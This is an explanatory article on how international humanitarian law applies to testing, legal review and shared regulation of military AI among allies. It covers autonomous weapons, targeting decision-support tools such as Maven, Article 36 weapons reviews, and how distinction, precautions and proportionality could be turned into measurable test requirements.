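# Shared testing and regulation of military AI under international humanitarian law

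## Military AI, the laws of war and why allies would test together

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is any AI that armed forces use, from weapons that pick their own targets to software for intelligence analysis, cyber operations and supply. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how states and armed groups may fight. Its main sources are the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols, and customary rules, which come from the consistent practice of states. The treaties do not mention AI, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, points out that they still apply to it because IHL governs all means and methods of warfare.

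States that fight together now often use the same data and software, but each tests and approves its systems under its own rules.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to the position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2026), its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape or a radar signal, and it strikes when the reading matches a stored "target profile", for instance the outline of a type of armoured vehicle. The person who activates the weapon therefore cannot know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Such weapons do not have to use AI, and the definition includes landmines and the automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Apart from mines, militaries have mostly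 used them against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and with an operator able to intervene.

Russia used one very differently in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators launched a small fixed-wing drone, a Molniya, towards a petrol station, and onboard software that could recognise objects such as propane tanks chose the final aim point. On its approach the drone hit the wall of a block of flats and exploded near people sheltering below, killing three civilians. The account comes from a New York Times investigation, summarised in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Ukrainian officers and the specialists who examined the wreckage supplied the evidence, so it comes from one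 side of the war. But it is unusually direct, because the recovered computer modules were unencrypted and investigators could read which classes of object the drone was to attack.

In *Lethal algorithms*, McAuliffe calls this partial autonomy because people had picked the general area. It still counts as autonomous under the ICRC's definition, because software picked the object to strike. By the same definition, a Ukrainian drone that hit a Russian tank in November 2025 after losing its radio link was not autonomous, because a person had chosen the tank and the software only steered.

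A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends options, such as possible targets, while a person makes the decision. Militaries now use these systems regularly in war, mostly for planning, targeting and judging the effects of attacks, according to the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026). The best known, the Maven Smart System, began in 2017 as the Pentagon's Project Maven, an aid for analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame. It now combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Maven took an observed threat, weighed the available forces and presented a commander with options.

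The United States relied on Maven in the joint campaign with Israel against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds. One strike that day hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press accounts attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by late November, so it remains unclear how much Maven contributed.

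Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish the two kinds of system by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon system that mistakes a civilian for a soldier attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system kills someone only if a person believes it and acts on it. That person's role can be reduced to almost nothing. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode and an "auto-fire" mode, so its crew can move it from one category to the other by changing a setting. An operator with a long list of targets and little time may approve whatever the software suggests. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time people have to check targets is "exceedingly small".

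### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

IHL places three duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction means aiming only at military targets. These are enemy fighters who have not surrendered or fallen wounded, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and objects that contribute to the enemy's military action at the time and whose destruction would bring a definite advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution means taking every feasible step to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing the weapon carefully, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

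Suppose an army has requisitioned a grocer's lorry to carry a dozen soldiers to the front, and an enemy commander is watching it through a drone's camera. The lorry is a lawful target while it carries the soldiers, but it becomes a civilian object again once it is empty and back with the grocer. An identical lorry behind it may be full of fleeing families. Distinction means telling these cases apart. If the lorry stops beside a crowded market with the soldiers still aboard, they remain lawful targets, but proportionality requires the commander to judge whether stopping one lorry is worth the deaths of perhaps forty shoppers. IHL sets no fixed ratio for this judgment, but such an attack would be very hard to defend. To take precautions, the commander checks again that the soldiers are still aboard, waits for the lorry to leave the market, picks a smaller munition, and aborts the attack if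 a bus pulls alongside.

A decision-support system might show this commander a map pin marked "troop transport", and the commander would have to decide how far to trust it. An autonomous weapon system set to attack lorries of that shape poses a harder problem, since nobody will look at the particular lorry before the strike. In the ICRC's view, the commander must then judge, when activating the weapon, every strike it might make over its whole area of operation and running time.

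States and other warring parties, not machines, owe these duties, and they can only carry them out through people. Additional Protocol I addresses some of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In 2019, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, endorsed guiding principles, including that accountability cannot pass to machines (Liivoja 2025, *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*). States also broadly agree that people must keep a part in decisions to use force, using terms such as human judgement and control, but they disagree on the wording and on how much IHL requires.

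Liivoja also argues that IHL indirectly creates a need for reliable weapons, which matters for testing. IHL does not explicitly require reliability, but an operator who cannot anticipate what a system will do can hardly take precautions to spare civilians.

### Testing and legal review

Militaries find out what a system does through test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testers run the system and record the results, and evaluators judge them. Verification checks whether the system meets its written specification, and validation checks whether that specification suits the job soldiers will give it. The manufacturer usually tests first, government engineers repeat and extend the trials on ranges and in simulators, and troops then try the system in conditions close to those in the field. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that, for AI, TEVV has to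 continue throughout the system's life, including when its software is updated.

Testers measure the features that somebody has requested. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features in their AI tools that prevent such harm, and so do not get them.

In a legal review, a state checks whether it can lawfully use a new weapon before doing so. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the treaty's parties to carry out this check. Lawyers lead the review and ask whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances. If testers found that a drone mistook one civilian lorry in fifty for a military one by day, and one in ten at dusk, the reviewers would have to decide whether an army may use it at all. They could restrict it to daylight and to areas that civilians have left.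 Reviewers depend on testers for the facts, but testers have no authority to decide the legal questions.

A system can pass testing and fail legal review, or the reverse. A shell might work perfectly and still be unlawful because its fragments do not show up on X-rays. Assaad and Dorsey think that Gospel and Lavender, which Israel has reportedly used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle have passed a legal review. They attribute the problems mainly to the speed and volume of use. Blanchard and Bruun add that it is unclear how far legal review covers decision-support systems. Where it does not, testing may be the main formal check before an army starts relying on one.

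### What AI does to ordinary testing

Engineers write down how a conventional fuse should behave, and can usually trace a failure to a part or a line of code. Much of an AI system's behaviour comes from data. Developers show the software thousands of labelled pictures, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit the labels, without anyone writing a rule for what a tank looks like. Because testers have no such rule to inspect, they must sample the system's behaviour and infer the rest. Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble a dataset that captures every aspect of a battlefield.

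AI systems also tend to fail in tasks or environments their designers did not have in mind, and the failures can be hard for a user to notice, as Blanchard and Bruun note. A test result therefore holds only for the operating conditions (terrain, weather, targets, civilian presence and enemy action) for which a military has tested and approved the system. Enemies try to change those conditions. In Zaporizhzhia, according to Tom's Hardware, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The July strike also suggests that narrow tests can miss faults. According to the published account, the drone killed people because it hit a building on its way to the target, which a trial of its recognition software alone would not have predicted.

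Unlike a rifle, AI software can change after it passes its trials, because developers patch and retrain it and some systems can keep learning in service. Its use can change too. Operators turned Maven, a video-analysis tool, to targeting, and Assaad and Dorsey argue that this kind of shift calls for a new legal review. Maven's components also change. As of April 2026, users could question it in ordinary language through Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but the Pentagon was preparing to replace Claude, with Google, OpenAI and xAI as candidates. Test results for Maven with one model would apply only in part to Maven with another. A military can address these changes by setting retest triggers, which are defined changes in software, data or operating conditions that require it to test or review the system again.

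### Why one ally's tests concern another

In a coalition, one state's drones might supply the images, a second state's software rank the targets, and a third state's aircraft drop the bombs. If the software's developers trained and tested it on images from different cameras, nobody knows its error rate in the operation. If two in every hundred targets were wrong, a thousand targets a day would include twenty wrong ones, unless someone caught them. The third state's officers have a duty of precautions, which they cannot sensibly meet without some idea of how often the list is wrong, so the second state's failure to test creates a legal problem for the third.

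Some allies already fight together and work with the same AI firms. The United States and Israel struck Iran together. In April 2025, NATO announced that it had bought a version of Maven, an AI-enabled warfighting system. Assaad and Dorsey name Meta, Google, Palantir, Anthropic and OpenAI among the firms that have partnered with the US military and with allies such as the United Kingdom, Israel, the Netherlands and Belgium. A flaw in a shared product could affect several armies at once, and an army that found it could warn the others if they had agreed to share such information.

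A state that receives an ally's system, or just its target list, can take the ally's word for its quality, which is quick but leaves the state's own commanders ignorant of how reliable it is. It can repeat all the tests, which takes time and may be impossible if the ally will not share the data. Or it can refuse, and lose much of the benefit of fighting together. Mutual acceptance, in which one state relies on another's test results or approvals instead of repeating them, can avoid these problems, but only if both states know what the tests measured and under which operating conditions. Allies have made some progress towards this on paper. Liivoja finds the American, British and NATO principles for military AI very similar in intent and scope, and all three call for reliable systems, but principles of that kind do not set a pass mark.

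Sharing test results has drawbacks. If five allies test a system independently, one may catch a flaw the other four missed, and that chance is lost if they all accept a single result. Detailed results also show where a system fails, so an enemy would want to steal them. These are strong objections to having every ally accept a single approval, but much weaker objections to common test methods with results open to allies who want to check them.

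The case for shared testing does not depend on a new treaty. The ICRC and many states want binding rules on autonomous weapons, while other governments hold that existing IHL is adequate. The CCW, which decides by consensus, agreed in November 2026 only to continue its work for another two years, Anews reported. Even a government that thinks existing law is sufficient needs tests to find out whether its systems can comply with it.

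A shared regime would have these parts:

1. Legal review of new weapons before use.
2. Test requirements that turn distinction, proportionality and precautions into things that testers can measure.
3. Tests of decision-support systems, including those built on language models, together with the people who operate them.
4. Common test practices, so that a result from one state means the same thing in another.
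5. Shared test sites and standards, and mutual acceptance of results.
6. Monitoring in service, with agreed retest triggers.
7. Responsibility for unlawful harm, including harm that involves several states' systems.

States could adopt these parts by treaty or through a political commitment, a public pledge that is not legally binding. Either way, they would have to reconcile different laws, secrecy rules and weapons.

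## Legal review of new weapons before use

Legal review has a firmer basis in existing law than any other part of a shared regime. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty therefore starts with early research and also covers finished weapons bought from abroad. Reviewers must apply every rule of international law that binds their own state, so allies that have joined different treaties can reach different conclusions about the same weapon. Belgium, for example, would have to refuse an anti-personnel mine that the United States might approve, because the United States has not joined the 1997 treaty banning such mines.

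Some of the states that negotiated the Protocol wanted an international body to judge new weapons. According to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), this proposal won little support, so each state was left to review weapons itself. Article 36 does not specify who should conduct a review, how, or who may see the result.

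### Whom the duty binds

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States and Israel have not, but both review their weapons anyway. Lawyers disagree about whether they have to. A state outside a treaty can owe the same duty under customary law if states generally follow the rule and do so because they believe the law requires it.

Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* why it is hard to establish that the duty to review new weapons is customary law. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, hardly any remain outside whose conduct could show that they feel bound without it. International courts have sometimes treated very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom despite this problem, and the argument is stronger when successive treaties contain the same rule. Buchan counts the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 as an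 earlier version of Article 36. That is generous, because the states that signed it did not promise to examine their own new weapons and only reserved the right to reach an understanding later about whatever weapons science might produce.

Buchan also sees two weaknesses in the argument that customary law requires weapons reviews. Many parties to the Protocol probably do not conduct reviews, and a rule that so many of its own parties neglect is a poor candidate for customary law. Also, neither of the two non-parties that conduct reviews calls them a legal duty. The United States treats them as policy and told the CCW's expert group that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel has said only that legal review is the best way for a state to ensure it uses only lawful weapons.

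Other lawyers derive a duty to review new weapons from rules that already bind every state. Lawand (2006) argues in the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* that because no state may use illegal weapons, every state has to check new weapons before fielding them. The ICRC also relies on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, in which states undertake to "respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. Buchan accepts that Article 1 requires some review, but a narrower one than Article 36 does. The state would have to check a weapon before its forces use it, but not while engineers are still studying it, and only against IHL, not human rights or environmental law. This middle position seems the most convincing. The United States could still answer that a state can respect IHL without a formal procedure if military lawyers check each operation.

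The dispute has had little practical effect so far because the United States does review its weapons. But a government can change a policy without breaking a treaty, and it can decide what the policy covers. American reviews cover weapons and weapon systems but not the wider "means or methods of warfare" in Article 36, an omission that matters a good deal for AI.

Few of the states bound by Article 36 are known to review new weapons. *Keeping up with conflict*, published in The Strategist in July 2019, put the number of countries known to conduct reviews at fewer than 20, and Buchan still relied on that figure in 2026. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2017) described the procedures of nine states. Seven of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden) now belong to NATO, which has 32 members, while New Zealand and Switzerland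 do not. Some other governments may review weapons without disclosing it, so these counts are minimums, but allies cannot rely on procedures they don't know about.

### A review from start to finish

Lawand's guide is the closest thing to a common manual. It is not binding, though experts from ten governments commented on drafts. An army might want to buy a drone that searches an area for military lorries and attacks them without further human approval.

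The army first sends the proposal to its reviewers. When Lawand compared published procedures, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used a committee, while Australia and the United States assigned reviews to a senior military lawyer who consulted others. Lawand wants both kinds of review to involve doctors, engineers and environmental specialists as well as lawyers.

The reviewers then need a file on the drone. It should contain:

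- a technical description, including the intended targets and the way the warhead does damage;
- performance data, such as the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, its failure rates, the area it affects, and whether those effects can be limited in time and space;
- medical data, such as the likely size of wounds, the death rate among victims, and whether a field hospital could treat the injuries;
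- environmental data, including how long any damage would last.

Reviewers also need to know how the army plans to use the drone, because they judge its normal or expected use and do not have to consider every possible misuse. If the file is inadequate, they should be able to order more tests. US Army rules already required developers to run experiments when its chief lawyer asked for them.

Reviewers first decide whether Article 36 applies. A drone with a warhead is clearly a weapon, and it counts as new if the army reviewing it has never had one, even if other armies have flown it for years. An existing weapon also counts as new if a modification changes its function.

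The reviewers next check whether the weapon is specifically banned. Treaties and customary law forbid poison, chemical and biological weapons, lasers designed to blind, and weapons that injure mainly by fragments invisible to X-rays, among others. They do not ban AI or autonomous weapon systems as such, so at this stage the reviewers look mostly at the drone's warhead and very little at its software.

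If no specific ban applies, reviewers turn to the general rules, one of which forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries to combatants out of proportion to the military purpose. Again, the software makes little difference, since a fragment wounds a soldier in the same way whether a person or software aimed the charge. The software matters more under the rule against indiscriminate weapons, which bans any weapon that an army cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects it cannot limit as IHL requires. For the drone, this depends on whether its software can tell a military lorry from a civilian one. Reviewers must also check for widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage, and consider whether the expected use would be compatible with proportionality.

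Lawand ends with the Martens clause, an old treaty provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule covers them. Reviewers who apply it as a separate test, as Lawand does, could reject an accurate drone that hunts people because they think machines should not make such decisions. Buchan thinks states have not accepted this reading and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. The United States told a CCW meeting in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. For weapons that target people, the outcome of a review could depend solely on which reading the reviewers adopt.

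The reviewers can approve the drone, approve it with conditions, ask for design changes or refuse it. Any conditions should go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures that soldiers follow. Lawand argues that after a refusal the state should stop the purchase as a matter of law. Goussac and Liivoja add that if reviewers find a weapon illegal, that finding should override all other advice, though a government can still turn down a lawful weapon for ethical, military or financial reasons.

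### Where AI strains the review

Reviewers have always depended on tests that other people carried out. With software that has learned from examples, even the developers may be unable to explain why it gets the right answer. Buchan warns that a weapon might do very well in tests at telling combatants from civilians through "more luck than judgement". For example, it might have learned to recognise soldiers by a desert background because the soldiers in its training photographs were in the desert.

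Good test results can also mislead if the training data has gaps or the system keeps learning in service. Buchan adds that an enemy might hack the system, or alter a school bus's appearance so that the system mistakes it for a military transport. He therefore wants technical experts to satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, reviewers might restrict the system to defence or to stable surroundings, require direct human control at all times, or refuse to approve it.

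The demand for explanations seems too strict on its own. Reviewers need an explanation mainly to predict what a weapon will do. Extensive test results from the intended operating conditions might justify approving a system that nobody fully understands, although an explanation would help reviewers judge how far those results apply to untested settings.

Companies hold much of this evidence. Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and ownership rights can stop companies from sharing performance data. They also note that buying AI can be more like buying a service that changes often than buying a tank. A lawyer who reviews only one version during the purchase may therefore be reviewing one that the army will never use.

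AI also changes which rules reviewers have to apply. An army's lawyers can approve a rifle without asking whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians, because the soldier holding it makes that judgement. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano argue that reviews should cover the targeting rules when a system makes such judgements itself. Whether the system is lawful then depends on where and when the army uses it. For example, a drone might be lawful to use against a column of lorries in empty desert but not beside a market.

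Proportionality is even harder to assess. Testers can measure how often a drone mistakes one lorry for another, but the drone's camera cannot show how much destroying a lorry would help the campaign that day. Reviewers can only ask whether the commander who launches the drone will know enough to make that judgment for the whole area and duration of the search.

### Whether decision-support software needs a review

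Article 36 does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". Lawyers broadly agree that a weapon is an instrument for killing, injuring or causing damage, and that its components can count as part of it. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, consider that a state must review a targeting sensor together with the missile system in which it is installed. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system, including its software, as a single weapon system because it proceeds from detecting a rocket to intercepting it without interruption. Lawyers disagree about software that gives its results to a person, who then decides.

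Those who favour reviewing such software rely on the word "means". By one common definition, means of warfare include non-weapon equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan applies this to three Israeli systems: Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups; Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets; and Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. Human analysts and officers act on the output before any strike, but the systems help determine whom and what the army attacks, so he concludes that Article 36 covers them. It would not cover software for mapping terrain or steering a ship.

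The practical argument for this reading is strong. Legal reviews are meant to catch unlawful ways of fighting before they are used, and a fault in software that proposes a thousand targets a day may kill more civilians than a fault in a shell, especially if officers have only seconds to check each target. A narrow reading would also let a state avoid reviewing an autonomous weapon system by requiring a person to press a button.

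Buchan argues that because the Where's Daddy? system leads attackers to family homes, a review should warn commanders about excessive civilian deaths and require a careful estimate of civilian deaths before each attack. It should also tell commanders to consider waiting until fewer people are there or using a smaller munition.

The case for leaving decision-support software out of review starts with the term "means" of warfare, which lawyers long used as little more than another word for weapons. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 US Army regulation limits weapon systems to components that directly injure or damage, which a target list does not do. The person who approves an attack still has to verify the target and weigh the harm to civilians, and Article 82 of the Protocol already requires parties to make legal advisers available to commanders. Intelligence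 officers have always produced target lists, some of them badly wrong, without a weapons review of the officers or their maps. If everything that informs an attack is a means of warfare, translation programs and weather forecasts might be too, and the few qualified reviewers would have less time for actual weapons.

Supporters of the narrow reading can also question what a review would achieve. Assaad and Dorsey think that even Gospel and Lavender could in principle have passed one. If reviewers asked only whether an army could use such software lawfully, they would nearly always have to answer yes.

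The worry about endless scope is the weaker of these objections, since Buchan's test excludes software that plays no part in identifying targets. The doubt about what a review would achieve is more serious, but it depends on what reviewers examine. Article 36 also covers methods of warfare, which Buchan defines as the way a force generally uses its equipment, as distinct from the tactics of particular soldiers. A plan to have a small team approve hundreds of computer-generated targets a day looks like a method under this definition, so reviewers could ask how long each check takes and how often the team rejects a suggestion. The wide reading therefore fits the purpose of Article 36 better, but the law is unsettled. An army using Maven might have one ally that reviewed it as a means of warfare and another that never reviewed it.

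### Repairs, and the problem of secret national reviews

Several lawyers have proposed ways to adapt reviews to AI without a new treaty, but campaigners for new rules doubt that this can be enough. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the provision, points out that states do not have to show their reviews to anyone, no international body checks whether they comply, and there are no agreed standards for reviews. The group argues that states seeking autonomous weapons should not be the only ones to decide on them, because they may read the law narrowly and reach inconsistent results. Buchan accepts that governments have good security reasons for secrecy, but notes that it leads outsiders to doubt whether the reviews are rigorous, or happen at all.

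Weapons reviews are not entirely secret. Lawand explains that parties to the Protocol must tell one another about their review procedures, though not their findings. In 2001, an American official reported that most US review reports were unclassified and that the public could request them. Sweden's reports also fell under its law on public access.

#### Reviewing each function

Goussac and Liivoja support a proposal by Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, to review a system function by function. Reviewers list what the system does, identify the functions that international law regulates, and check whether the system can perform each one lawfully. The lorry-hunting drone takes over several tasks from a soldier: finding a lorry, deciding whether it is military, checking that nothing has changed, and calling off the attack if something has. The principle of distinction governs deciding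 whether the lorry is military, and the duty to take precautions governs the later check and calling off the attack. Reviewers would ask for test results on each task and give any task the drone performed badly back to a person.

This approach largely avoids the argument over whether decision-support systems count as means of warfare. Lavender, for example, sorts fighters from civilians, and the law regulates that task either way. But a system can pass review on every listed function and still fail as a whole, as the Zaporizhzhia strike suggests.

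The method can help somewhat to make national reviews more consistent. Allies could agree on a list of functions and the rules that apply to each without revealing anything about a particular weapon, so their reviewers would at least examine the same things. However, an ally could not learn from the list whether another state's reviewers had accepted weak evidence.

#### Starting at the design stage

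Article 36 already applies when a state is studying a weapon. Norway's directive called for a review in the concept phase, and Belgium's called for one as early as possible. Lawand favoured early review mainly because of cost, since a state that waits may spend years developing a weapon it cannot lawfully use. Early review also matters for AI because early choices of training data shape much of what the software later does. *Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024) treats data as a key point at which to build in compliance with IHL. A lawyer who joins the project early can, for example, ask for pictures of civilian lorries at dusk while they are still cheap to collect.

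Early review is difficult when the army did not commission the software. Companies and volunteers write civilian code that later ends up in military systems, and Afina thinks it may sometimes be impossible to trace everyone who contributed. According to Buchan, the duty to review such software begins once a state sees a military use for it. Early involvement can also compromise reviewers, who may later have to judge designs they helped to shape.

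Early review does little about secrecy and may make it worse, because governments guard weapons most closely while they are developing them. An ally that buys the drone years later will have had no say in its design. The buyer can still require the seller's design and test records in the contract, and Lawand expects buyers to obtain all the relevant data before they sign. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the December 2025 draft from the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, also supports reviews from the study stage onwards, but only as something states "should" do in addition to meeting their existing legal obligations.

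#### Approving only for stated conditions

Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects its own targets. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers could approve it and give commanders a checklist that limits its use to the first set of conditions. Australia's guidance already allows reviewers to find a weapon generally lawful subject to stated "employment considerations".

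Conditions on a weapon's use are useful only if soldiers can tell when they no longer hold. Rain is easy to see, but it is much harder to notice that the enemy has started disguising its lorries. Some conditions also require an additional check. Buchan would allow an autonomous incendiary weapon to attack only structures or unoccupied vehicles, so a person or a machine would have to establish that a vehicle is empty.

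Of the three repairs, this one is the easiest to reconcile with secrecy. The soldiers who operate a weapon must know the conditions on its use, so a state can also share those conditions with allies fighting alongside them without releasing the whole review. But the conditions are sensitive too, because an enemy who learned that a drone may not fly at dusk could move its lorries then.

#### What allies can share

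None of these fixes would let one ally simply adopt another's legal conclusion. Lawand states that a buyer must do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's opinion or on another state's evaluation. The United Kingdom follows this practice even for equipment that another country's forces have already reviewed and are using. The two states may have joined different treaties, and the buyer may plan to use the weapon in ways that the first state never considered.

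Governments have begun to compare their methods for reviewing new weapons. Six of them, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, proposed a set of good practices to the CCW in 2022, and France has suggested that states exchange information on their procedures. According to a summary on the law blog barnoldlaw (2024), Australia's military convened a meeting in Sydney in April 2024 for governmental and independent experts from eight countries, the second such meeting in two years. Article 36 does not prevent states from also exchanging test data and conditions of approval. This would give the receiving state's lawyers better evidence, but they would still have to write their own legal opinion.

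## Turning the rules of war into measurable test requirements

Allies can exchange test data usefully only if they agree on what the tests should measure, and IHL gives them principles but no quantities. The draft text on autonomous weapons before the CCW's expert group in August 2026 would have states test in "realistic and variable" environments and make targeting functions "adequately predictable and reliable". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls these clauses essential, but the draft, as summarized there, gives no figure for "adequately".

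Somebody therefore has to turn each legal duty into things a tester can count or time. In the earlier example of the drone that searches for army lorries, the software examines each lorry in the camera's view and either flags it as military or passes over it.

### Distinction

An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, breaks this duty into four steps. The attacker gathers information, judges how reliable it is, decides whether the law permits an attack on the object, and confirms that the weapon will hit that same object. Testers can put numbers on every step except the legal decision. For the lorry drone they can record:

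- how often the camera finds a lorry at all, at each distance and in each kind of light;
- how often a flag is right, and whether the flags that the software scores as 90% certain are right nine times in ten;
- how often the drone loses the lorry it flagged and follows a neighbouring one;
- how far from the lorry the munition lands.

Image-recognition tests help with the legal decision only as far as an object's appearance shows whether it is civilian or military. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, imagine an attacker who sees a civilian lorry full of building supplies in an area where enemy forces operate. To spare it, the attacker must recognise first that it is a vehicle, then that it is a lorry and not a tank, then that the lorry is civilian, and finally that its load is meant for civilian building work and is not, say, ammunition. Testers can check the early steps with enough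 pictures of lorries. The last step is much harder to test, because a camera may show bricks without showing who will use them.

The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, whose status does not depend on how they are being used. The CCW draft of December 2025 contained this restriction, but it had been removed by August 2026, and the ICRC wants it restored. Trabucco and Heller count a purpose-built army lorry as military by nature, so testing whether software recognises one gives useful evidence of whether it can distinguish military objectives from civilian objects. That is not true of a requisitioned grocer's lorry, because software that learned to flag it would also flag every other grocer's lorry of that model.

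An average error rate can hide the mistakes that matter most. If a system wrongly flags 10 of 950 ordinary civilian lorries and 10 of 50 ambulances in a test, its overall error rate is only 2%, but it has flagged one ambulance in five. Testers should report a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the system assigned each label to each true type of object. An ally with many ambulances on its roads can then look up the error rate for ambulances.

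Testing whether a system attacks people lawfully is harder than testing it on lorries, because soldiers who raise their hands in surrender immediately become unlawful to attack. Testers can stage surrenders and count how often the system breaks off its attack. Nathan Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that such a test captures most of what the law requires, because a soldier must express surrender clearly and machines can recognise raised hands or a dropped rifle. The ICRC replies that there is no single agreed sign of surrender, and that a soldier laying down his weapon may look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it. A good score on staged surrenders would not answer this objection, because actors make only the gestures that testers have thought of.

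### Precautions

The duty to call off an attack when the facts change is the easiest of the three to measure. Testers can have a bus pull up beside the target lorry, then measure how long the operator takes to notice, how often the abort command gets through (including when the enemy jams the radio link), and how close to impact the command still works.

These figures must be consistent with one another. If the drone flies at 30 metres a second and the operator needs eight seconds to see the bus, decide and press the button, the drone covers 240 metres in that time. The video must therefore show the bus clearly from at least that distance. If a team tests the radio link and the camera separately, both could pass without revealing that the operator has too little time to act.

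For weapons that give the operator no way to intervene, the ICRC wants an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a backup that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. Testers can measure failures of these devices as they would for any fuse. The ICRC adds that the devices alone do not fulfil the duty to take precautions. If a commander could feasibly use another weapon that allows someone to stop the strike, the rules on precautions may require that weapon. Testers should therefore put alternative weapons through the same trials, because a commander cannot tell from one weapon's results which choice spares more civilians.

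A test cannot settle how much precaution is "feasible". Sari describes feasibility as a standard of conduct, under which the attacker must do what is practicable in the circumstances but need not succeed every time. What is practicable depends partly on the danger to the troops who would gather more information and on competing demands for scarce reconnaissance aircraft. Testers can report that a second pass over a lorry halves the error rate, but whether a commander under fire must order that pass depends on conditions at the time.

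### Proportionality

Proportionality compares expected civilian harm with expected military advantage, and civilian harm is the easier of the two to test. Armies estimate it before an attack from the munition's blast, the strength of nearby buildings and the number of people likely to be inside. Testers can check these estimates against what happened, but they should look beyond the average. Suppose a tool predicts two civilian deaths for each of ten strikes, and nine strikes kill nobody while the tenth kills twenty. The average prediction was right, but the tool badly underestimated deaths in the one strike where a warning would have mattered. A better test measures how often the actual number of deaths exceeded the top of the predicted range.

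Good data on civilian harm are scarce. An army that has just bombed a street often cannot send anyone to count the dead. The ICRC also holds that attackers must consider all reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of cutting off a hospital's electricity. Investigators may need months to trace those effects.

Military advantage is even harder to measure, because it depends on the campaign rather than on anything a sensor can detect. States also disagree about what to weigh. According to the ICRC, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and several others assess the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than strike by strike. A strike on a single radar may seem unjustified on its own but reasonable as part of a plan to disable an air-defence network.

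Whether civilian harm is "excessive" is a judgement about how it compares with the expected military advantage, and no test can show that a commander got it right. Armies do use numerical limits on civilian harm. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models' targeting choices, takes its threshold for acceptable civilian harm from US military doctrine, which calls it the Non-combatant Casualty Value. An officer can use such a figure to decide when to stop, but it is a policy limit, and an attack below it can still be unlawful if the target has little military value.

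Assaad and Dorsey write that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into these systems, and that doing so may not be technically possible. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, however, argues that AI is likely to make some of the vaguer parts of targeting law more objective. That seems right for estimating harm, because better data reduce guesswork, but wrong for weighing that harm against military advantage, which depends on values. SIPRI (2023) found that governments seem to agree that IHL does not stop people from using autonomous functions to support and inform these judgements.

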